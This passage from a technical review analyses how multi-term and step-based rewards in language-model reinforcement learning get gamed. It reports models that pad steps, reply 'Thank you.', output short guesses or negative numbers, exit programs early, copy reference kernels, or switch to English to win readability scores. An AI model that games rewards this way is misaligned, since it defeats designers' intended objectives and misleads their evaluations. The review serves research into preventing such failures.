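The sum is over all the steps in the answer. When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so an ordinary program that adds up rewards returns approximately the minimum.

Suppose an answer has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, and the model adds ten padding steps that score 0.9 each. Leaving out the reward for correctness, the totals are:

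| Rule | Four steps | With ten padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| Clip, with η at 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, and summation amplified their advantage over steps that attempted one, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training on the minimum score instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers alone.

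Adding steps can't raise the minimum step score, so using the minimum as the reward removes the incentive to pad but can favour answers with too few steps. At training step 270 of the run without verified answers, the step-based reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening highly even when nothing follows. They saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

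Adding verified answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. This average overstates the method's benefit, because almost all of the gain over verified answers alone came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, on which the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average across the other four benchmarks improved by less than one point. The mixture also did best on the two other models tested, beating verified answers alone by about three to four points, so there is probably some benefit.

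Checking answers didn't prevent every run from collapsing. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for a general 7-billion-parameter model, a few long, repetitive answers began to pass the answer checker at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving such answers zero reward barely helped, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

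### Paying only for net progress

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) returns to differences in potential to reward agents that work through a series of images. Such an agent may have to read text in one image, save it, and use it several images later. A program divides each task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent has met with valid evidence. A subgoal counts only if everything it depends on also counts. The potential is roughly the share of subgoals met, with partial credit for retrieving saved records. The reward at each step is the change in potential minus a penalty for errors.

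Chen and colleagues prove that potential-based rewards are the only progress rewards that sum to zero over every loop. Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward when progress moves from φ to ψ, both between 0 and 1. They call F loop-neutral if its sum is zero over every sequence of moves that returns to its starting level. They show that F is loop-neutral exactly when F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h.

One direction is the familiar cancellation. Round a loop, each h appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. For the other direction, assume that every loop pays zero and define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x. The loop from 0 to x and back pays zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 also pays zero:

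h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0

Rearranging gives F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ), which completes the proof.

A cumulative reward, which pays the current level of progress at every step, does not cancel over a loop, because an agent can keep earning it by standing still. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and lasts 20 steps. An agent that meets nine subgoals on the first step and never answers earns 20 × 0.9 = 18. An agent that progresses steadily and finishes on the last step earns only 10.5. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the first agent earns 0.9 and the second earns 1. Rewarding the change also limits the error from a faulty checker. If the measured progress is never wrong by more than ε, the total reward is wrong by at most 2ε, while a cumulative reward over 20 steps could be wrong by 20ε.

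Loop neutrality is a weaker guarantee than Ng's. Chen and colleagues don't discount, and they don't set the final potential to zero, so an agent's total is its final progress minus its initial progress, less any charges for errors. The agent is therefore trained to maximise the leftover potential that Grześ warned about. This suits the task, because progress reaches 1 only when the agent has met every subgoal and answered correctly. If the measure of progress were wrong, the agent would learn the wrong task even without a loop.

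The comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model and the same training budget for each reward. An episode counted as complete only if the agent met every subgoal and gave the right answer.

| Progress reward | Completed, 500 test episodes | Completed, 200 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Cumulative progress | 22.6% | 12.0% |

Over the 500 episodes, rewarding changes in progress gave a completion rate 3.2 percentage points higher than the cumulative reward did (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6). The cumulative reward did slightly worse than no progress reward. This would be expected if it encouraged stalling, but completion rates alone can't show that the agents stalled. The advantage of rewarding changes over giving no progress reward is less certain. It amounts to ten episodes, and the agents trained without a progress reward met a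 larger share of the individual subgoals (54.1% against 51.8%).

The benefit looked larger in a 7-billion-parameter model. With the update method held fixed, replacing a final-answer reward with the progress reward raised completion from 53.5% to 60.0% on a separate set of 200 episodes. The swap changed both what the agent is rewarded for and how often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding differences.

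## How the easiest term takes over during training

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to cycle through the same states within an episode. It does not prevent a feedback loop in training itself, which can occur even when each episode is a single answer rewarded once. As rewarded behaviour takes up more of each batch, other behaviours become rarer, and these may include the only ones from which the model could learn to satisfy a harder reward term.

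### Why common behaviours get bigger updates

Consider a policy that chooses among a few behaviours. It keeps a score θⱼ for each behaviour j and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

πⱼ = exp(θⱼ) / Σ exp(θₖ)

If behaviour k earns rₖ on average, the policy's average reward is J = Σ πₖrₖ. Raising θⱼ slightly raises πⱼ at the rate πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) and lowers every other πₖ at the rate πⱼπₖ. Adding up the effects on J gives

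∂J/∂θⱼ = πⱼrⱼ − πⱼ Σ πₖrₖ = πⱼ(rⱼ − J)

The term in brackets is the advantage of behaviour j. Each update therefore changes a behaviour's score by the product of the step size, its probability and its advantage. The probability appears because a behaviour can affect the update only when the policy samples it.

Suppose a policy has two ways of succeeding, which it uses 30% and 10% of the time. Each earns a reward of 1. The other 60% of the time it fails and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so both ways of succeeding have an advantage of 0.6. But the score of the common one rises by 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6), while the score of the rare one rises by only 0.06 (0.1 × 0.6).

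This is close to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how types with different fitness spread through a population. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) gives it in this form:

dxₐ/dt = xₐ(fₐ − φ)

Here xₐ is the share of type a, fₐ is its fitness and φ is the average fitness. If the shares are probabilities and fitness is expected reward, the bracket is again the advantage. The logarithm of a share then grows at a rate equal to the advantage, however small the share is. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the change in each score has an extra factor of πⱼ. The natural gradient is a variant that corrects for how strongly each score affects the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this correction removes the extra factor and reproduces the replicator equation.

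The extra factor matters most when two behaviours earn the same reward. In the example, the replicator equation would raise both scores by 0.6 and keep the ratio at three to one, whereas the ordinary policy gradient increases the ratio.

### The value of a head start

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under these dynamics, every behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward eventually dies out. Among behaviours that tie for the maximum, the one that starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead. A head start therefore decides the outcome only when there is a tie, and otherwise affects how long the best behaviour takes to win.

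Convergence to the best action can take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves an upper bound on the shortfall in reward after t updates that is proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever had. The bound is 100 times looser if c is 1% than if it is 10%.

The research group Geodesic simulated a case in which an honest way of doing a task succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always works. The policy learned the hack when both started out equally likely. If the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest way first and switched to the hack only after much more training. Real training uses a limited number of samples per update, so chance also affects which strategy the policy learns. In the simulations, runs with identical starting points learned different strategies depending on what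 the policy sampled in the first few steps. Larger batches and smaller updates made the results vary less.

These are toy models with three possible outcomes, and Geodesic says they don't prove that language models behave the same way. In an experiment closer to a real case, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on a mixture of two invented characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model learned to play each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1, and accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although they were the same questions with a different label. Because the researchers built in the two characters, the experiment shows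 how completely training can suppress a behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

A similar narrowing may occur among different ways of solving one problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models with a single reward for correct answers, so there was no auxiliary term to take over. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, both with GRPO and two of its variants. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of answers that updates tend to raise or lower together. They prove that while accuracy holds up, training concentrates nearly all the probability for each question on a single strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy, and that higher accuracy requires more of them. Training would therefore reduce the variety of strategies that the model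 needs to stay accurate.

Both theorems rest on strong assumptions about the relative sizes of the learning rate, the answer length and other quantities. Huang and colleagues also found that all the models they checked, with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, had more than the predicted minimum number of strategies, but this would also be true if the predicted minimum were far too low. The better evidence is that deliberately keeping several strategies in use raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong alternatives.

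### Learning one objective at a time

Feedback can make one part of an objective crowd out another even if the best policy satisfies both. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out for a policy that faces two situations and has two actions, where each situation calls for a different action. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in each situation, and the objective is their sum. The two situations share one parameter, which favours one action over the other, so learning about one situation partly undoes learning about the other. J₁ changes at the rate

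dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the rate for J₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.006. The stronger skill improves at the expense of the weaker one.

If the same policy instead learned from examples labelled with the right action, its updates would not depend on how often it picks that action by itself, and J₂ would rise at a rate of 0.12 at the same point. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also notes that the probability of the sampled action scales its update in reinforcement learning but not in imitation.

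Schaul and colleagues calculate that, for starting points near zero, the chance that one objective initially improves while the other gets worse is more than one half. Once the policy has learned the first objective, it rarely gets the second one right, so progress nearly stops. These plateaus disappeared when the policy learned from random actions or from labelled examples, which is strong evidence that the feedback caused them. In this model the policy eventually learns both objectives, so the dominance is temporary, although a designer who stops training on a plateau wouldn't see that.

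### Two rewards and three actions

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Each reward is either 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three actions, here called failing, being brief and solving. Failing earns nothing. Being brief always earns the brevity reward and also earns the correctness reward with probability η, the compatibility of the two rewards. Solving earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing.

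With a compatibility of 0.1 and a primary success rate of 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Action | Both rewards | One reward | Neither | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Being brief | 10% | 90% (brevity) | 0% | 1.10 |
| Solving | 10% | 81% (correctness) | 9% | 1.01 |

Their first theorem covers any symmetric combination of the two rewards, meaning one that stays the same when they are swapped, as long as it is higher for one success than for none and no lower for two than for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of being brief goes to 1 under GRPO, whatever the starting probabilities. The theorem applies to the average update, without sampling noise or the KL penalty.

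The proof compares being brief with solving under the same random draws. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, being brief always earns one reward, while solving earns one with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. Being brief therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. In GRPO, raising one answer's reward never lowers its advantage if the other answers in the group stay the same, so being brief has a higher average advantage than solving at every stage of training. It also has a higher average advantage than failing, and its probability relative to failing rises with every update until failing disappears. Because advantages average to zero over the policy's choices, once only two actions remain, being brief must have a positive advantage and solving a negative one, so being brief takes over.

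Solving can become more common while the policy still sometimes fails. Li and colleagues start from a policy that fails 50% of the time, is brief 5% of the time and solves 45% of the time. The average summed reward is about 0.51, so being brief has an advantage of 0.59 and solving has one of 0.50. Multiplying these advantages by their probabilities gives score changes of 0.03 and 0.23. Solving gets the larger update because it is nine times as common. Under the plain policy gradient, the probability of being brief falls below 1% before it starts to recover, and at that point the policy solves about 99% of the time.

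### What the sum explains and what feedback explains

This theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because being brief has a higher average sum than solving, 1.10 against 1.01. The gap of 0.09 is the chance that solving earns nothing. Any method that maximises the sum ends with a policy that is always brief, so the choice of reward explains the final policy without reference to feedback.

Feedback delays the takeover from this starting point, because being brief is rare at first and gets few chances to receive an update. Li and colleagues count 10,235 updates with GRPO, and 19,637 with the plain policy gradient, before the probability of being brief reaches 99%. If scores moved by the advantage alone, as in the replicator equation, about 750 updates of the same step size would be enough.

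The takeover can look sudden because brevity becomes more likely slowly at first, then much faster. Let p be the probability of being brief once failing has died out. With a step size of 0.1, each plain policy-gradient update raises p by about 0.018p²(1 − p)². Going from 1% to 10% takes about 5,300 updates, while going from 10% to 90% takes about 1,500. The loop gain also rises, with one update multiplying p by about 1.0002 when p is 1% and by about 1.003 when p is 30%.

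The same arithmetic makes the shift slow to reverse. Suppose the designer notices the problem when the policy is brief 99% of the time and changes the reward so that solving is worth 0.09 more. Returning to 99% solving would take about 12,000 updates, because the policy now rarely samples solving.

Feedback can also determine which action training ends with, but only when the actions have the same average sum of rewards. Being brief and solving have the same average sum if the primary success rate is 1, and Li and colleagues prove that training then ends with whichever starts out more likely. They also ran a version with sampling noise in which the two rewards were incompatible and solving always succeeded. When the starting probabilities were 42% for being brief and 28% for solving, all 300 runs ended with the brief action. When the two were equally likely at the start, 1,000 runs split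 about evenly.

Whether the takeover counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer values. A designer who values brevity and correctness equally should accept the result, since 1.10 is better than 1.01. If correctness should get 90% of the weight and brevity 10%, the takeover lowers the true reward from 0.83 to 0.19. In this example, the plain policy gradient would push the policy towards solving if brevity had less than nine tenths of the weight of correctness, though GRPO's normalisation can cancel such weights on hard prompts.

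The model also holds both success rates fixed. In real training, a policy gets better at what it practises, which probably makes the takeover worse. A policy that rarely attempts a full solution has little chance to raise ρ, which would close the gap.

### Adding brevity to correctness

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. A correct answer to a maths problem earned a reward of 1, as did an answer of fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

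Training Qwen3-1.7B on correctness alone raised pass@4 from 0.140 to 0.481, with answers averaging 328 tokens. When it was trained on the sum of the two rewards, the average answer shrank to nine tokens and pass@4 ended at 0.138. Asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the model gave only a final answer, 1, when the correct answer is 4.

The total reward was higher for a short guess than for a long attempt at a solution. After training on correctness alone, the model answered correctly about 31% of the time, so a long attempt had an expected reward of about 0.31, compared with at least 1 for a nine-token guess.

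Once guesses are common, GRPO keeps the policy producing them. Take a group of eight answers in which seven are short and wrong, so each earns 1. If the eighth is correct but long, it also earns 1, and every advantage is zero. If it is long and wrong, it earns 0 and gets an advantage of about −2.5. Only a solution that is both correct and short earns more than a guess. The model can't first learn to solve problems at length and then learn to be concise, because a long correct solution earns no more than a guess.

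Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other auxiliary rewards, given for a negative final answer, a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds, and a program that exits within 3 milliseconds. No correct program they measured was fast enough to earn the last reward. The table shows pass@4.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Before training | Correctness alone | Rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
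| Short answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Short answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

In every row, the model trained with the auxiliary reward did far worse than the model trained on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, nearly every final answer became negative, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. With the 3-millisecond reward, more than 90% of programs exited almost immediately.

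Summing the reward terms makes a model worse than it was before training, except for Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward. That model also ended at nine tokens per answer, but its pass@4 rose from 0.076 to 0.220, so training had evidently improved its guesses. About 21% of its individual answers were both correct and short, almost as high as its pass@4, so its four attempts must usually have been the same guess. Pass@4 therefore puts a collapsed model at a disadvantage, because an ordinary model gains much more from extra attempts. On single attempts, even the collapsed Qwen3-1.7B, at about 12%, may have been no worse than before training.

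After training on the summed reward, about 20% of the larger model's programs were both correct and faster than the human reference solution, compared with 16% after training on correctness alone. The model gained some of the speed the designer asked for, but its programs were correct much less often.

These experiments are good evidence that an easy auxiliary reward can overwhelm correctness in real language models. Li and colleagues also saw correctness collapse in two Llama models and in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with the reward for negative answers. But they designed the auxiliary rewards to be easy to earn, and a limit of 200 tokens is severe for hard maths problems, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary combinations of rewards fail. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct prevented most of the damage.

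### Reward-profile collapse

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a much more generous length reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens earned the full length reward, which then fell to zero at 3,000, the maximum length.

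Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy term fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length terms together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Answers became much shorter, and most were wrong even though they were well formatted and within the length limit.

Yuan and colleagues call this reward-profile collapse. An answer's profile is its list of separate scores. In the first stage, profile aliasing, different profiles add up to the same total, so the update treats them the same. For example, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both score 1 if neither earns anything for length. In the second stage, shortcut lock-in, the easier terms improve first, and answers that satisfy only those terms fill the batch.

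The fall in accuracy gives a rough estimate of the lock-in. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight answers, and the accuracy term has no effect on the update when all eight are wrong. If every problem were equally hard, this would happen in about 9% of groups at an accuracy of 0.258 and 47% at 0.090. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the true shares were probably higher, but they would also have risen as accuracy fell.

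Unlike in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, a full solution of up to 2,800 tokens loses no reward here. A correct, well-formatted answer within the limit earns 3, and a well-formatted wrong guess earns 2, so the best possible policy would satisfy all three terms. That makes this case better evidence of a trap in the learning process, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that guessing earns more on average on hard problems. A long attempt at a hard problem can reach the limit before the model closes its answer tags and so lose all three terms. After training, accuracy fell most on the hardest tests, as both explanations would predict.

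### A search agent with five terms

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a slower decline. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search tool. Its reward added a score for correctness and a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages, then subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. The bonus and penalties did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

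At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference about 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the share of grounded answers was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when answers grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests the limit wasn't the cause.

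Verma blames the plain sum, but later runs complicate this. A model trained on correctness alone also collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600. Another run with a plain sum did not collapse, though its results were worse than those of a version that added the auxiliary terms only when the answer was correct. The auxiliary terms may therefore have made training more stable while drawing the model away from correctness. The fall in exact matches between steps 500 and 1,000 fits a takeover better than the later collapse does, but this evidence comes from one run, and some of Verma's tests during training used only about 36 questions per dataset.

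### Sums that still improved accuracy

Simply adding the reward terms together often works, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same sum damaged one model and helped another. The table gives averages over three maths benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Format before | Format after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.9 | 37.5 | 25.6 | 94.4 |
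| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 8.5 | 15.9 | 19.9 | 97.8 |

DeepSeek-Math-7B started with much lower accuracy, so it had less accuracy to lose from shorter attempts. Most of its gain came from the easier problems in MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 21% to 36%. On the much harder AIME competition, accuracy fell from 0.6% to zero. The model may have learned to finish and present solutions it could already nearly produce, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

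The training method matters too. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was also trained on the same equal sum with PPO, an older method that estimates the average reward with a second network. Its accuracy ended at 54.3%, close to where it began, and format compliance reached only 53.5%, so the easy terms hadn't taken over. These are single runs, and the gap between PPO and GRPO might shrink if the runs were repeated.

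A sum is also safer when its terms tend to rise together. Yuan and colleagues trained models on highly correlated scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and all three improved when weighted equally. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the correctness score rose from 55.3 to 77.2 out of 100. The same network supplied both the training reward and these scores, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases. On questions that required citations, results varied by dataset. Llama-3.1-8B's correctness rose from 45.8 to 60.0 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, which asks for longer explanations, its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8 while citation quality nearly doubled.

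## How normalisation changes the influence of each term

A term's influence depends on how much the term varies within a group of answers, so that influence can change during training even if the weights stay the same. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel a weight completely.

### Two groups of eight answers

Suppose a model is rewarded for correctness and format, each scored 0 or 1 and weighted equally. At each of two points in training, it writes eight answers to the same maths problem. Early on, two answers are correct and four have the right format. Later, two are still correct, but all eight have the right format.

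| Answer | Early: number | Early: advantage | Later: number | Later: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 1.89 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | – |
| Wrong, right format | 3 | 0.38 | 6 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 3 | −1.13 | 0 | – |

These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version would make them about 6% smaller.

A wrong answer in the right format becomes more likely after the early update and less likely after the later one, although the reward weights have not changed. If the terms are uncorrelated within a group, the variance of the total reward is the sum of w²σ² over the terms, where w is a term's weight and σ is its standard deviation. Each term's share of that variance measures its influence on the group's advantages. The format term's share is 57% in the early group and zero in the later one.

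For a term worth 0 or 1, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that earn it. This is largest when half the answers earn the term and zero when all or none do. An easy term therefore loses its influence as the policy learns to earn it consistently, which most designers would want. But correctness also loses its influence when every answer is wrong, and any auxiliary term that still varies then determines the whole update.

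*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for large groups. If the terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. A designer who adds a score out of 10 to a score out of 1 may create such a gap unintentionally.

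### How a weight disappears

Take a group of n answers, none of them correct, in which k earn an auxiliary reward of w and the rest earn nothing. The mean is kw/n, and the standard deviation is w√(k(n − k))/n. The advantage of an answer that earned the reward is therefore

(w − kw/n) / (w√(k(n − k))/n) = √((n − k)/k)

Normalisation cancels the weight w. If one answer in eight receives the reward, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether w is 1 or 0.1. If seven receive it, the eighth answer has an advantage of about −2.65. A failed attempt at a real solution can therefore receive a large negative update because of a term that the designer gave a very small weight.

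The division preserves the relative influence of terms inside a group, because the whole total is divided by the same number. *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that it does change how much the group contributes to the update. If the auxiliary term has a weight of 0.1, a group whose rewards differ only in that term should count for a tenth as much as one whose rewards differ only in correctness, but after the division both count equally.

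One correct answer in a group is enough to restore the auxiliary term's small weight relative to correctness. Suppose one answer earns 1 for correctness, another earns only the auxiliary 0.1, and the other six earn nothing. The correct answer's advantage is 2.63, and the auxiliary-only answer's is −0.11, down from 2.65 when no answer is correct. The risk that the auxiliary term dominates therefore depends on how often a group contains no correct answer, which becomes more likely as accuracy falls.

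Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) suspected a similar effect in *Kevin*, where they trained models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own kernel. They suggest that when the model couldn't write a correct kernel, the copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, so normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. If one copy were the only rewarded answer in a group of 16, its advantage would be about 3.9.

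Baronio and colleagues didn't test this by training without the division. The copies also earned the main score, so the case doesn't involve a small auxiliary weight. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which could solve more of the tasks but also found shortcuts until they tightened the checks.

Normalisation can amplify noise just as it can amplify a small weight. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that if a group's answers are nearly equal in quality, most of the variation in a learned reward may be error, which the division scales up to full size. In its tests, removing the division improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

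### Keeping the weight by not dividing

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group earns only the auxiliary reward and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 0.875 at a weight of 1 and 0.0875 at a weight of 0.1. The advantage therefore shrinks in proportion to the weight, as intended.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be in their three-action model before the auxiliary action takes over from solving. The table gives this limit as a fraction of the primary weight, for groups of eight answers, none of which can earn both rewards.

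| Primary success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting at 85% solving | GRPO, starting at 60% auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The zero means that even a weight of 0.001 was too large. This was true from both starting points when the success rate was 0.2 or less.

On easy prompts, dividing by the standard deviation protects the primary term. If seven answers are correct and one earns a smaller auxiliary reward, that one gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the difference. On hard prompts, the division removes the protection a small weight was meant to provide. A training set usually contains both kinds of prompt, so a weight that looks safe on average may fail on the hardest problems. Dr. GRPO's threshold also falls as prompts get harder, but it doesn't depend on the starting point and reaches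 zero only when attempts to solve the prompt never succeed.

### Normalising each term separately

Two methods normalise each term before adding them:

Aᵢ = w₁(r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁))/std(r₁) + … + w_K(r_Kᵢ − mean(r_K))/std(r_K)

Here K is the number of terms, and r₁ᵢ is answer i's score on term 1. MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) sets every weight to 1. Liu and colleagues developed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which allows different weights and then normalises the sums again across the whole batch. A term that is constant within a group contributes nothing under either method.

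Normalising each term separately preserves some information that GRPO loses. In the early group above, GRPO gave the same advantage, 0.38, to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. The formula with equal weights gives the first 0.73 and the second 0.42, because fewer answers were correct than were in the right format. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two reward terms. If one answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, before the batch step.

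They also argue that GDPO would preserve a signal when three answers each total 1, with two earning only the first term and the third earning only the second. This is wrong if the weights are equal, because the two normalised terms are exact opposites and cancel. GDPO's advantages are then zero too, so it can't help a model choose between answers that earn only the correctness term and answers that earn only the auxiliary term in such a group.

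*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores for the accuracy, coverage and language of image captions. It reports that normalising each score separately worked better than GRPO in its experiments. But treating different combinations of scores with the same total alike is a fault only if the designer wanted something other than the total.

GDPO also limits the influence of a term with a small weight in a group with no correct answers. If only one answer in the group earns an auxiliary reward with a weight of 0.1, its advantage is 0.26 before the batch step, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. The batch step would undo this if correctness did not vary within any group in the batch. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates how much the step enlarges advantages when there is only one term. If only a quarter of the groups contain variation,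 their advantages double.

### What separate normalisation can distort

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect multiplies each raw reward by w/σ, its weight divided by its standard deviation within the group. If the designer meant the weights to apply to the raw rewards, GRPO follows them more closely because it adds the rewards before normalising. If half the answers in a group score 0.98 for length and half score 1.00, GDPO gives this trivial difference the same influence as an even split between right and wrong answers. The distortion is smaller when every score is 0 or 1. In groups of eight, it then makes one term's effective weight at most about 1.5 times another's.

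Separate normalisation can still keep an easy term influential until every answer in the group earns its reward, whereas under GRPO the term's influence shrinks as it approaches saturation. For example, if seven of eight answers have the right format, separate normalisation gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 for format alone.

Adding more terms also dilutes the influence of correctness. Ichihara and colleagues show that with K uncorrelated terms, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the MO-GRPO advantage. Each term therefore accounts for an equal share of the variance, so with five terms, correctness accounts for a fifth. *What Broke & Why* attributes the failure of a five-term GDPO run to such dilution. None of the four GDPO variants in its logs beat a baseline that made auxiliary rewards depend on correctness. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one variant was unstable or crashed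 and another ran out of memory.

Correlated terms distort the weights in a different way, because what they share enters the sum more than once. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, format a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.98. After separate normalisation, format's covariance with the sum is 0.3 + 0.98 = 1.28, almost the same as accuracy's 1.29. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the shared part before adding the terms. In a maths experiment with these weights, where the two rewards were nearly identical, the correction made format's effective weight negative, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

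### Where separate normalisation helped

Normalisation has helped most clearly when terms are on different scales. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. With GRPO, a Llama model learned to write English instead of Japanese, which earned a readability score of 0.99 in one example. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO.

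In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs after GRPO weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Penalising the wrong language lowered these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, so changing the reward also fixed most of the problem. In Japanese, scaling each score by a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured before training, prevented reward hacking about as well as MO-GRPO did, which suggests that the benefit came from putting the scores on similar scales.

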